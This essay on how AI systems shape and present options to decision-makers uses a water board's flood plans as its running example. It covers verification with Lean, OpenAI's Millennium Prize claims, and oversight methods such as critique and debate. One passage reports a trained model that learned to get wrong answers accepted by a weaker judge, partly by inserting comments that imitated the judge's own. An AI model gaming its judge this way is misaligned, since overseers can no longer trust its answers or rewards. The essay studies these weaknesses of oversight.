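Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, measured what this does to people's choices. For each of 1,000 Facebook users, they repeatedly asked GPT-4o to choose between two pages the user already followed. The model tended to pick the more popular page. Telling it about the user reduced this effect by more than half, but it then chose from a narrower range of topics, as if each person had only her most typical interests. The effects were small, and the study used a random pick from each pair to represent what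 the user would have chosen.

In the second study, 348 people picked films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. A model given no information about the person again made much more conventional choices than people did. But a model given a summary of the person's ChatGPT history chose less conventional items than the person did, contrary to the first study. So personalised agents may not make people more alike in every setting.

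More encouragingly, the same study found that when a model sorted the catalogue for some participants, their own choices were about as varied and unusual as without the sorting. These participants could see all 150 items and knew what they liked. A board reading 100 flood plans is less able to take in all the options and less sure of what it prefers.

Sameness is a bigger problem when many decision-makers use the same model. The Anthropic researchers drew the favoured options at random, so the model pushed some of their 50 analysts towards one option and some towards the other. A model in ordinary use may favour the same option for everyone. If 50 water boards consulted a model that always favoured movable gates, and followed it as often as those analysts did, 43 of them would choose gates. Anyone comparing the boards might mistake these for 43 independent judgements. Obozrevatel reports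 a similar concern about research teams and public policy.

### Ways to limit the menu writer's power

Getting options from several sources makes it more likely that at least one is suitable, but it does not help the board identify which one. Suppose three systems each have a 60% chance of recommending a plan that suits the board, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of the three plans is suitable is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the board cannot tell the plans apart and picks one at random, however, its chance of getting a suitable plan is still only 60%. The board also has three times as much to read, and having more plans to compare creates more chances for errors in the assessments to rank the wrong one first.

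Independent options are also hard to get, even from different systems. Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared it to a river and many of the rest to a weaver (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025). Three suppliers may likewise have trained their flood models on the same records. Giving one system several different aims is cheaper and possibly more useful. The engineers could ask for the best plan that keeps the village, the best without movable gates and the best that the board could strengthen later. The plans would still share any error in the damage model, but they would not all be versions of one idea.

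The board could also require the menu to include keeping the old dykes, with a price and a damage forecast like any other plan, so that members can see what they would get if they rejected the rest. Improving that fallback would help more. If the board repaired the weakest stretches first, it could more safely turn down a poor scheme, though it might pay for work that the final scheme makes useless.

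A status quo option has its own drawback, because people choose an option more often when someone labels it the status quo. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated this in 1988, and *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeated one of their experiments with five language models. The models chose how to divide money between car safety and highway safety, and all of them favoured whichever division was described as the existing one. The board could reduce this bias by listing the old dykes as one plan among others, without the label.

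An AI recommendation may have the opposite effect. TecnoAndroid describes experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say that they did not know. Seeing an AI suggestion made them much less willing to say so, even though the researchers had deliberately made the suggestions wrong. Members who ought to reject every plan may also find it hard to do so when the system recommends one.

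Limits set in advance are a stronger remedy. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2010), Mark Armstrong and John Vickers study a principal who can check any project an agent proposes but cannot see the agent's other options. She therefore announces beforehand which projects she will permit. Armstrong and Vickers found that she should forbid some projects that would benefit her, since the agent might otherwise propose those and not mention better ones.

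Suppose the system always has a gate plan worth 20 to the board, sometimes also has a farmland plan worth 70, and proposes the gate plan whenever the rules allow. If the board permits any plan that is better than nothing, it gets 20. If it permits only plans worth at least 50, it gets 70 when the farmland plan exists and nothing otherwise. The stricter rule is better on average if the chance that the farmland plan exists is above 20/70, or about 29%.

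The board cannot use this exact rule, because it cannot check how good a flood plan is. It has to set limits on things its engineers can check, such as the price, the number of homes demolished or whether every gate is a type already in service. Such limits will sometimes exclude the best plan, just as a rule written by chess experts would have forbidden some of AlphaZero's best moves. To miss fewer good plans, the board could let the system submit a few that break the limits, on a separate list with the broken limit noted for each.

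Another remedy is to ask the system what it left out and why. Aghion and Tirole mention a case in which this works. If one of the possible projects would harm the principal, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her information that rules that project out. But she has to be able to verify the information. A system can write a plausible reason for discarding a plan even if it wasn't the actual reason, and nobody could read a reason for every plan it simulated. The engineers could instead ask for the best discarded plan of each kind and the assumption that counted most against it. If a plan to flood farmland was rejected only because of the price assigned to a hectare, members could change the price and see whether the system then proposes it.

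Finally, people can add plans of their own, and they should write them before they see the system's. Aghion and Tirole note that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the documents are finished usually have to accept the thesis. In the Anthropic trial, analysts who already had a view kept it in 40% of the cases where the agent favoured the other option. This gives some support to starting early, though those analysts may just have been more confident. Villagers and farmers could also submit plans, and they may think of things that neither the engineers nor the training data would suggest.

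This takes weeks of skilled work, and most of the human plans will probably be worse than the system's. They will also look worse than they are, because the system has repeatedly adjusted its own plans to lower the damage its model predicts, so they will score well on that model even where the model is wrong. Before anyone compares the two sets, the engineers should have the system refine the human plans in the same way, with instructions to keep whatever makes each one different.

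## Checking an option without following the reasoning behind it

Once the water board has a menu of plans, somebody has to find out whether they are good. This can be easy even if nobody can follow how the system produced them. Suppose you want two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8051. You could try dividing by each prime in turn until you reached 83, the 23rd prime, which works. Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² gets there at once, because that equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A machine might give you 83 and 97 with no explanation. In every case you can check the answer in seconds by multiplying. *Verification*, in this sense, is checking a result without having to follow how it was found.

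Some claims are much harder to check. For example, the obvious way to confirm that no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 8053 is to repeat the whole search. The board's engineers can confirm that a plan fits the budget by adding up its costs, but the claim that no cheaper plan is as safe is harder to check because it covers every plan the system could have considered.

### What Lean checks

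For a long time, the only way to check a difficult proof was to have experts read it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) still described the correctness of research-level proofs as hard to establish without them. Another way is to use Lean, a programming language for mathematics and a proof assistant like the software that checked the proof of Kepler's conjecture. People or AI systems write the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Writers can mark a gap with the word "sorry" or assume extra axioms, so a reader should check that the finished file contains neither. The reader then doesn't need to know whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

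Translating a proof into Lean can take a lot of code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to translate. The written proof could cite a deep earlier theorem, but Lean's library did not include that theorem, so the code had to prove it from scratch.

Lean's acceptance of a proof does not establish that the formal statement is the one people meant, that the code matches the written paper, or that anyone understands the result. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that, for a set of AI proofs from last summer, a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem. Suppose someone wants a proof that every dyke over ten metres high is safe, but the file defines "dyke" so that none is over ten metres. Lean will accept the proof because no dyke could make the statement false, but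 the board will have learnt nothing about whether its dykes are safe.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have tried to find out whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. A real fluid cannot do this, so if the equations allow it, they would no longer describe the fluid at that point. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million.

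On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this breakdown can happen. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the motion stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. The company's AI system proved C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. This does not settle whether the motion can break down without an outside force.

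The successful group had about 10,000 AI agents working at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes effort produced about 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 700 years to read them all. Checking the result took far less time. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, produced a Lean version in 17 hours.

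A month later, *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reported that this code does not match the written paper. One step of the written proof has to show that an infinite sum, with one term for each pair of whole numbers, is finite. Its terms shrink with the cube of the distance from (0, 0), which is fast enough. This requires controlling four more derivatives (rates of change, their rates of change, and so on) of one function than of another. In the Lean code, the terms shrink with the fourth power, which requires controlling five more. Both sums are finite, so neither version is obviously wrong, but Lean has checked only the version with five. The code also uses a different bound on the effect of pressure, with a different argument for it.

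Bastounis and colleagues give a much simpler example of how such a mismatch can hide an error. A user gave ChatGPT a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the file, which does prove the theorem, but the user's own proof is still wrong.

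They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down, but more to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, because Lean may never have checked that step.

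Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, but that wouldn't prevent anyone from comparing a single paper with a single file. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the suspect step, it identified the difference between four and five derivatives in under four minutes. OpenAI could have run the same comparison before publishing.

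The water board could have a similar problem if the supplier simulated one version of a plan and then sent drawings of a later one. The forecast might be sound for the earlier version but not for the one in the drawings. Before they study the forecast, the engineers should check that the simulated plan has the same dyke heights and gates as the drawings.

### The 722 manuscripts

More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement complaining that OpenAI had rushed out its Navier–Stokes announcement without writing the proof up properly or citing earlier work, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). An advisory group that OpenAI had set up then urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing (Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of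 math problems solved by its unreleased model*).

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which its model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

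Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of OpenAI's main results have a Lean version. This fits OpenAI's claim, reported in Information Age (2026), to have formalised 300 of them, if each manuscript counts as one main result. A company representative said that about half of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

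Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One had a wrong plus or minus sign, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. The company says its own audit found these problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

Three manuscripts are only 0.4% of the total, but that is not the error rate, because nobody could have checked the rest in a day. Knowing the number of failed attempts would help people estimate the error rate. Suppose a model solves 350 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for only 2% of the other 3,650. That makes 73 wrong proofs, or 17% of its 423 apparent solutions. So a model that rarely writes false proofs can still have many among its results if most of the problems are too hard for it. A Lean check would catch nearly all of these false proofs.

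Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. Alex Townsend, of Cornell University, thinks the company should have released the verified manuscripts first.

Experts also had to work out which results were worth their time. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one of the 30 had a Lean proof, according to Infobae.

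### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a result on another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. Mathematicians still wanted a proof that the theory "exists", meaning that someone can define it exactly, without approximations or contradictions. OpenAI claimed to have this proof. The prize also requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles, and OpenAI did not claim to have proved this.

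The written proof was 1,147 pages long, and the public could not read it. OpenAI had asked the Nobel prize-winning physicist David Gross to form a committee to examine it. He recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026). The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. The mathematicians' advisory group called for its immediate release, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post on the blog of Columbia University mathematical physicist Peter Woit.

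On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Its members had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and they published the code. They withheld the written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). They released the proof in late November, after what they called "a good deal of controversy", according to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*.

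Lean saved the physicists on the committee a great deal of work. Unlike the referees of Kepler's conjecture, they didn't have to read the proof itself and could concentrate on what the million lines proved.

But Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it was not what the prize problem asks for. The official description, which Jaffe wrote with the physicist Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" unless the proof also establishes certain properties of the theory. Roughly, weak existence means that a series of approximations must have a limit, but little is known about that limit. A commenter on *Secret Unified Physics Slop* warned that the limit could be a theory without interactions, reached by a complicated route.

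Woit is a harsh critic of OpenAI and dismissed some of the released material after only a quick look. But this objection is stronger because anyone can look up the exclusion, though only an expert can say whether the new theorem falls under it. Jaffe also sat on the committee, so its members presumably knew about the exclusion. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Running Lean again would not settle the dispute, which is about what the problem requires.

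The definitions in a formal proof matter as much as the theorem. In *New Member*, a post on Lean's online forum, Washburn (2025) announced a 9,250-line proof of the whole Yang–Mills problem, built on his own framework and, he said, without gaps or extra axioms. Even if Lean accepts every line, someone who knows the physics has to judge whether his definitions describe Yang–Mills theory. Mathematicians still regarded the problem as open when OpenAI announced its result fifteen months later.

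The committee could have let others help by publishing everything at the start. Within hours of the code's release, outsiders were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof. If the water board appoints a panel to check the flood plans, it should publish whatever the panel relies on, so that people who live behind the dykes can hire someone else to check the plans.

### Whether a proof nobody understands is useful

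Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age that a colleague found a solution to one of his favourite problems among the 722 manuscripts and tried to read it. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lee asks whose job it should be to make sense of such papers. At a Royal Society meeting in London in late October, many mathematicians criticised how AI companies had handled their models' results, according to Hindustan Times.

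They object partly because mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, since the method may solve other problems. A verified proof that nobody can read confirms the theorem but does not give them the method.

People can verify a result first and understand it later. Woit, though hostile to OpenAI's physics claims, says a badly written paper may be worth digging through if it has a Lean-verified proof of something new and important, because the reader knows there is something in it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen writes that an OpenAI model had proved a theorem about quantum games that he left open in 2016. He presumed the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, but he expected to need time to understand it. He could already see that it started from his own paper and went further with techniques from other fields.

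The reply is convincing as long as people work to understand and explain the proofs. But they will not get to most of the 722 manuscripts soon, and they may find explaining a machine's proof less rewarding than finding their own.

How much it matters that people can't follow the reasoning depends on what the result is for. If a bank's security relied on nobody being able to factor 8051, a thief who had the two factors could break it, however he found them. The reasoning matters more for a flood plan. The village stays dry if the dyke holds, whether or not anyone knows why, but unlike a proof, the dyke needs maintenance, which the board must provide for the rest of the century. If the river shifts or a gate supplier goes bankrupt, engineers who don't know why the plan works will find it hard to tell which parts they can safely change.

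### From calculation to waiting

A program like Lean cannot check most options. Those options differ in what people have to do to find out whether they are good, and in how long that takes.

Calculation is the quickest check. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes many candidate programs, scores them and develops the best. By the end of May 2025, a team of mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of them and matched the best known solutions to 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). When solutions to a problem can be scored, a computer can confirm that a new solution beats the old one, but not that it is the best possible.

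Engineers often rely on simulation, which can check a design before anyone builds it but is only as accurate as the model it uses. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that an evolutionary program had designed. The antennas looked like bent paper clips, and engineers checked the design by simulating it and then measuring real copies. The base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, shows the risk of relying on simulation alone. It sank during a test in a fjord in 1991 because a computer model had underestimated the shear forces in some of its concrete walls by about 47%. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted that the walls would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which they had failed.

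Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz, of Stanford University, looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two himself, and Co-Scientist, the company's AI research agent, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's reduced the scarring and helped the cells regenerate. This is encouraging, but five drugs is a very small sample. If the same five had been divided at random, Co-Scientist's three would have included both effective drugs 30% of the time. Drugs that work in cells may also fail in patients, so they still need trials.

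Some policies can go through a trial too. In the late 1990s, Mexico introduced cash payments to poor families in 320 of 506 villages first, so that researchers could compare them with the rest. But often people can find out whether a policy works only by adopting it. In 1989 Mexico City banned most cars from the road one weekday a week, depending on the number plate. In 2008 the economist Lucas Davis found no evidence that the ban had improved the air, and some evidence that people had bought extra cars to get round it. Learning this took nearly twenty years and a careful statistical study, and the effects of most policies are much harder to measure than pollution.

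Sometimes the people who choose an option won't live long enough to learn whether it worked. Finland has built a repository, Onkalo, to keep spent nuclear fuel isolated for about 100,000 years. Engineers can test the copper canisters and the rock, but nobody alive today will learn whether the whole design lasts that long.

### When ideas arrive faster than tests

DeepMind describes validation as the bottleneck in AI-assisted science, because agents have made ideas easy to generate while experiments are still slow and expensive. Cells need time to grow, and a catalyst that AlphaEvolve ranks first is unproven until someone makes it and measures it. DeepMind builds such agents and has an interest in presenting them as prolific, but mathematicians describe much the same problem. Thang Luong, a researcher at DeepMind, calls it "proof indigestion".

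If a laboratory can test ten candidates a year and one candidate in twenty works, it will find one that works every two years on average. An AI system that suggests ten times as many candidates of the same quality won't improve that rate, because the laboratory can still test only ten a year. But if the system ranks candidates well enough that one in ten of those tested works, the laboratory will find one a year on average. More testing capacity would also help. DeepMind recommends that governments invest in shared laboratories and automated ones, though it acknowledges that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields.

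One of the company's own success stories shows how much depends on testing. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024 he asked Co-Scientist the same question without telling it his unpublished answer. Within two days it returned five explanations, with his at the top. DeepMind writes that this would have saved his team years. It would have saved them some years, but he recognised the right answer quickly only because his team had already done the experiments. Without them, he would have had five plausible explanations to test.

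### How the board can check the flood plans

No single check is enough for a flood plan, because its parts differ in how people can test them:

| Part of the plan | How the board can check it | When it will know |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and amount of clay | Calculation | Within days |
| Water levels in a storm of a given size | A separately built simulation, compared with past floods | Within months |
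| Whether a new type of gate closes in a strong current | A scale model, then one full-size gate | In a year or two |
| Whether the raised dyke holds | A test stretch, loaded until it fails | In a year or two |
| Total flood damage this century | Living with the result | After decades |
| Whether the historic quarter matters more than 310 homes | No test | Never |

A dyke can be tested until it fails. In 2008 Dutch researchers built one, filled it with sensors and made it collapse.

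The board can't check the total damage over the century in advance, but it can check some of the assumptions behind the forecast. If a plan's low damage figure depends on a new gate and the gate jams in a trial, the forecast is wrong regardless of which storms come. A successful trial would be weaker evidence that the forecast is right, because the model could still be wrong about how often severe storms occur.

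The board risks favoring whatever is easiest to check. People have been raising dykes for centuries, but setting aside farmland may never have been tried in this valley, so a board that rejected every untested idea would probably raise the dykes each time. It could instead test the farmland idea by flooding one field to see how fast the water drains and what happens to the soil.

Trials are expensive, so the engineers should start with the cheap checks and drop the plans that fail them. They can then spend the trial money on questions that affect many of the remaining plans and could change the choice. If 40 plans rely on the same new gate, one full-size trial of the gate provides evidence about all 40. Drilling under the village helps only with the plans that would build there, and wastes money if the board would reject those plans whatever the drill found.

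## Using AI systems to judge the options

Before the board must choose a flood plan, no test can settle questions such as how much damage each plan would leave over the century or which untried idea deserves an expensive trial. AI systems could help the board's engineers and members judge such questions, and researchers have mostly studied critique, decomposition and debate as ways to do this. In all three, the final judge is a person or a smaller AI model that is less capable than the systems whose work it assesses.

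### How the methods work

Critique is the simplest method: one system gives an answer, another points out flaws in it, and the judge reads both. This works if flaws are easier to recognise than to find. An engineer might never notice that a 300-page plan counts the same pumping station twice, but she can confirm it in a minute if a critic gives her the page numbers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which critiques written by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics also reported flaws that did not exist.

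Decomposition means splitting a question until people can judge the parts, then combining the answers. For a damage forecast, the engineers might separately judge how often big storms come, how high the water rises, which streets flood and what the repairs cost. Each part has to be easier to judge than the whole, and someone has to know how to combine the answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that combining them is a serious difficulty, because the uncertainties in the parts may be related.

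Suppose the town floods only if the dyke, the pumps and an emergency gate all fail, and the engineers correctly judge that each has a 10% chance of failing in the worst storm. If the failures are independent, the town floods in one such storm in 1,000. If all three fail whenever rainfall exceeds the same design limit, the town floods in one such storm in ten. The engineers could therefore judge each part correctly and still be wrong about the town's flood risk by a factor of 100.

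In a debate, two systems defend opposing answers to the same question. They take turns replying to each other, and the judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for training AI systems as well as questioning them. A system that earns a reward for winning has an incentive to expose its opponent's errors. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

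### A flood-plan claim in a debate

Suppose one plan would let the river flood 300 hectares of farmland upstream, and is forecast to keep the town dry in the worst storm. System A argues that this forecast is correct, and system B argues against it.

A says that for eight hours the river would carry 200 cubic metres a second more than the town's dykes can contain, or about 5.8 million cubic metres in total, and that the farmland, flooded two metres deep, holds 6 million. B replies that the fields would already be half full when the peak arrives, because water would start spilling into them a day earlier. A answers that an inlet gate keeps the water out until the peak. B says the drawings show a fixed sill and no gate.

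A board member who knows nothing about flood modelling can now check the drawings for the gate. If there is no gate, A's defence fails, and she has learnt something important about the plan without following the model. But she has checked only the point that B attacked. If B had missed the sill, A would have won with a false claim.

Some false claims are hard to refute because the errors behind them are hard to find. Suppose A supports its total damage figure with forecasts for 10,000 simulated storms, and 100 of these forecasts are far too low. B may be able to tell that the total is too low without knowing which forecasts are wrong. If B challenges one at random, the judge will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. Researchers call an argument like A's an obfuscated argument.

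Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 to address this problem. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true, and does not have to find the error. In the example, it could give every storm forecast a 1% chance of being far too low, which is enough to cast doubt on the total. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. The two systems repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something the judge can check. If the prover can't locate the errors either, it will find it hard to pick a probability that is clearly wrong.

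This is a mathematical result, and it requires that tiny changes in the probabilities not change the conclusion. A damage total may meet that condition, but a close ranking of two plans probably does not.

### What experiments on debate have found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments on debate, whose results disagreed and depended largely on what the judge could see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judges, some of them human, could not see. Debate helped the judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used AI judges and also tested debate without hidden information, where it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the gain in Khan's experiment may therefore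 have come from debaters quoting passages that the judge needed. Tests without hidden information are closer to the situation of the board's engineers, who can already see the drawings.

Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people. Each participant chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restrained an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. In the main condition, the participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic, so people began below chance, at 41.3% correct. After the debate, they were right 57.6% of the time. In another condition, a single system argued for one statement and answered the participant's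 questions, and accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement seems to have come from having an opponent, but these judges still got more than 40% of the questions wrong. Pooling their votes and giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the sample.

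AI judges gained less from reading the debates. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues' work suggests why results differ so much between models. They used programming problems and logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check, and let the critic either agree with an answer or attack it. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

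Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the board could easily test for the same condition. Before relying on a critic, the engineers can give it old designs with known faults and see whether it finds faults that they miss. They may not need a full debate either, because a single critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

A less adversarial format than debate may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two systems worked through their disagreements step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

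These systems had not been trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. Without a critic, the model learnt to get wrong answers accepted, often by inserting comments that looked like the judge's own. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the model as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near the peak for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

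The gain at the peak is small. The stability matters more, since someone without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. But the stability depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think the most critical open question is whether any of this applies to problems whose answers nobody can check.

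### Picking the more promising idea

Choosing which untried idea to pursue is one such problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models pick the research proposals that experienced researchers prefer. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident about.

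Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. The other leading models did no better than guessing.

The researchers' judgments are an uncertain standard. They agreed with colleagues only 53% of the time before discussion, counting every level of confidence, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when only strongly confident judgments were counted. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which is easy to fix. More often, they expected different results from the same experiment or gave different weight to qualities such as novelty and importance. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers was not necessarily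 wrong.

Some of the models' failures are hard to excuse, though. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also overrated proposals that neatly answered the question they were written for, although the models were told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

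The board should therefore be wary of letting a model decide which untried flood defence deserves a trial. The engineers may not be much better at this individually, but they can improve by discussing their reasons before settling on scores.

### When judges share their errors

If one AI judge is unreliable, the board might ask five and follow the majority. Suppose each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

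10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%.

If the five judges always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. Most real panels will fall between this case and fully independent errors. The middle column of the table shows a panel whose judges all give the same answer on half of the questions and err independently on the other half.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Shared on half of the questions | Always shared |
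|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 84% | 70% |

In the middle column, adding judges cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 85%, because on half of the questions all the judges give the same answer, right or wrong.

Models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) compared ten juries of three small models, which judged whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes. Three judges that were each right 89% of the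 time and erred independently would have reached about 97%.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect different AI systems to make some of the same errors. The systems may learn from the same data and go through similar training. Developers also train them to win human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they miss. A human reviewer may therefore be a poor safeguard against the errors that the systems share.

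Mixing models from different companies may help. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, seven AI judges discussed a debate, and their instructions gave some a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. With a mixture of models, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

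The board can check whether its AI judges share errors by testing them on past floods and recording which floods each judge gets wrong. If they all fail on the same floods, adding a fifth judge would help very little, and the board would do better to spend the money on a borehole.

### How presentation sways AI judges

AI judges also react to features unrelated to an option's merits, such as being the default or being labelled "status quo". In the shopping trials in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, people's choices moved by about 4 percentage points with the order of the products, 5 with ratings, 9 with price and 10 with added messages such as "best seller". Across the same features, some models' choices moved by more than 90 points.

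Part of this is reasonable, since an agent with no other instructions has good reason to prefer a cheaper or better-rated product, and an expert's recommendation may be worth considering. But the order in which the agent opened two pages is not a reason to prefer either one.

The board can remove some of these influences. The engineers could delete labels such as "recommended" and put every plan in the same format, then have the judge compare each pair in both orders. A hundred plans make 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 comparisons. These would take people months, but an AI system can do them quickly. If the judge picks a different plan when the order changes, the engineers should treat that pair as undecided.

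### Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

The board could also ask the system to explain why the plan it ranks highest is best, and see whether members find the explanation convincing. How much they learn from this depends on how often the system could write an equally convincing explanation for a bad plan.

Suppose half of all damage forecasts are sound, and the system can write a convincing explanation for 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that a forecast is sound from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose a critic attacks each convincing explanation, and 90% of the explanations for sound forecasts survive, compared with only 40% for unsound ones. If an explanation survives, the chance that its forecast is sound rises from 51% to about 70%.

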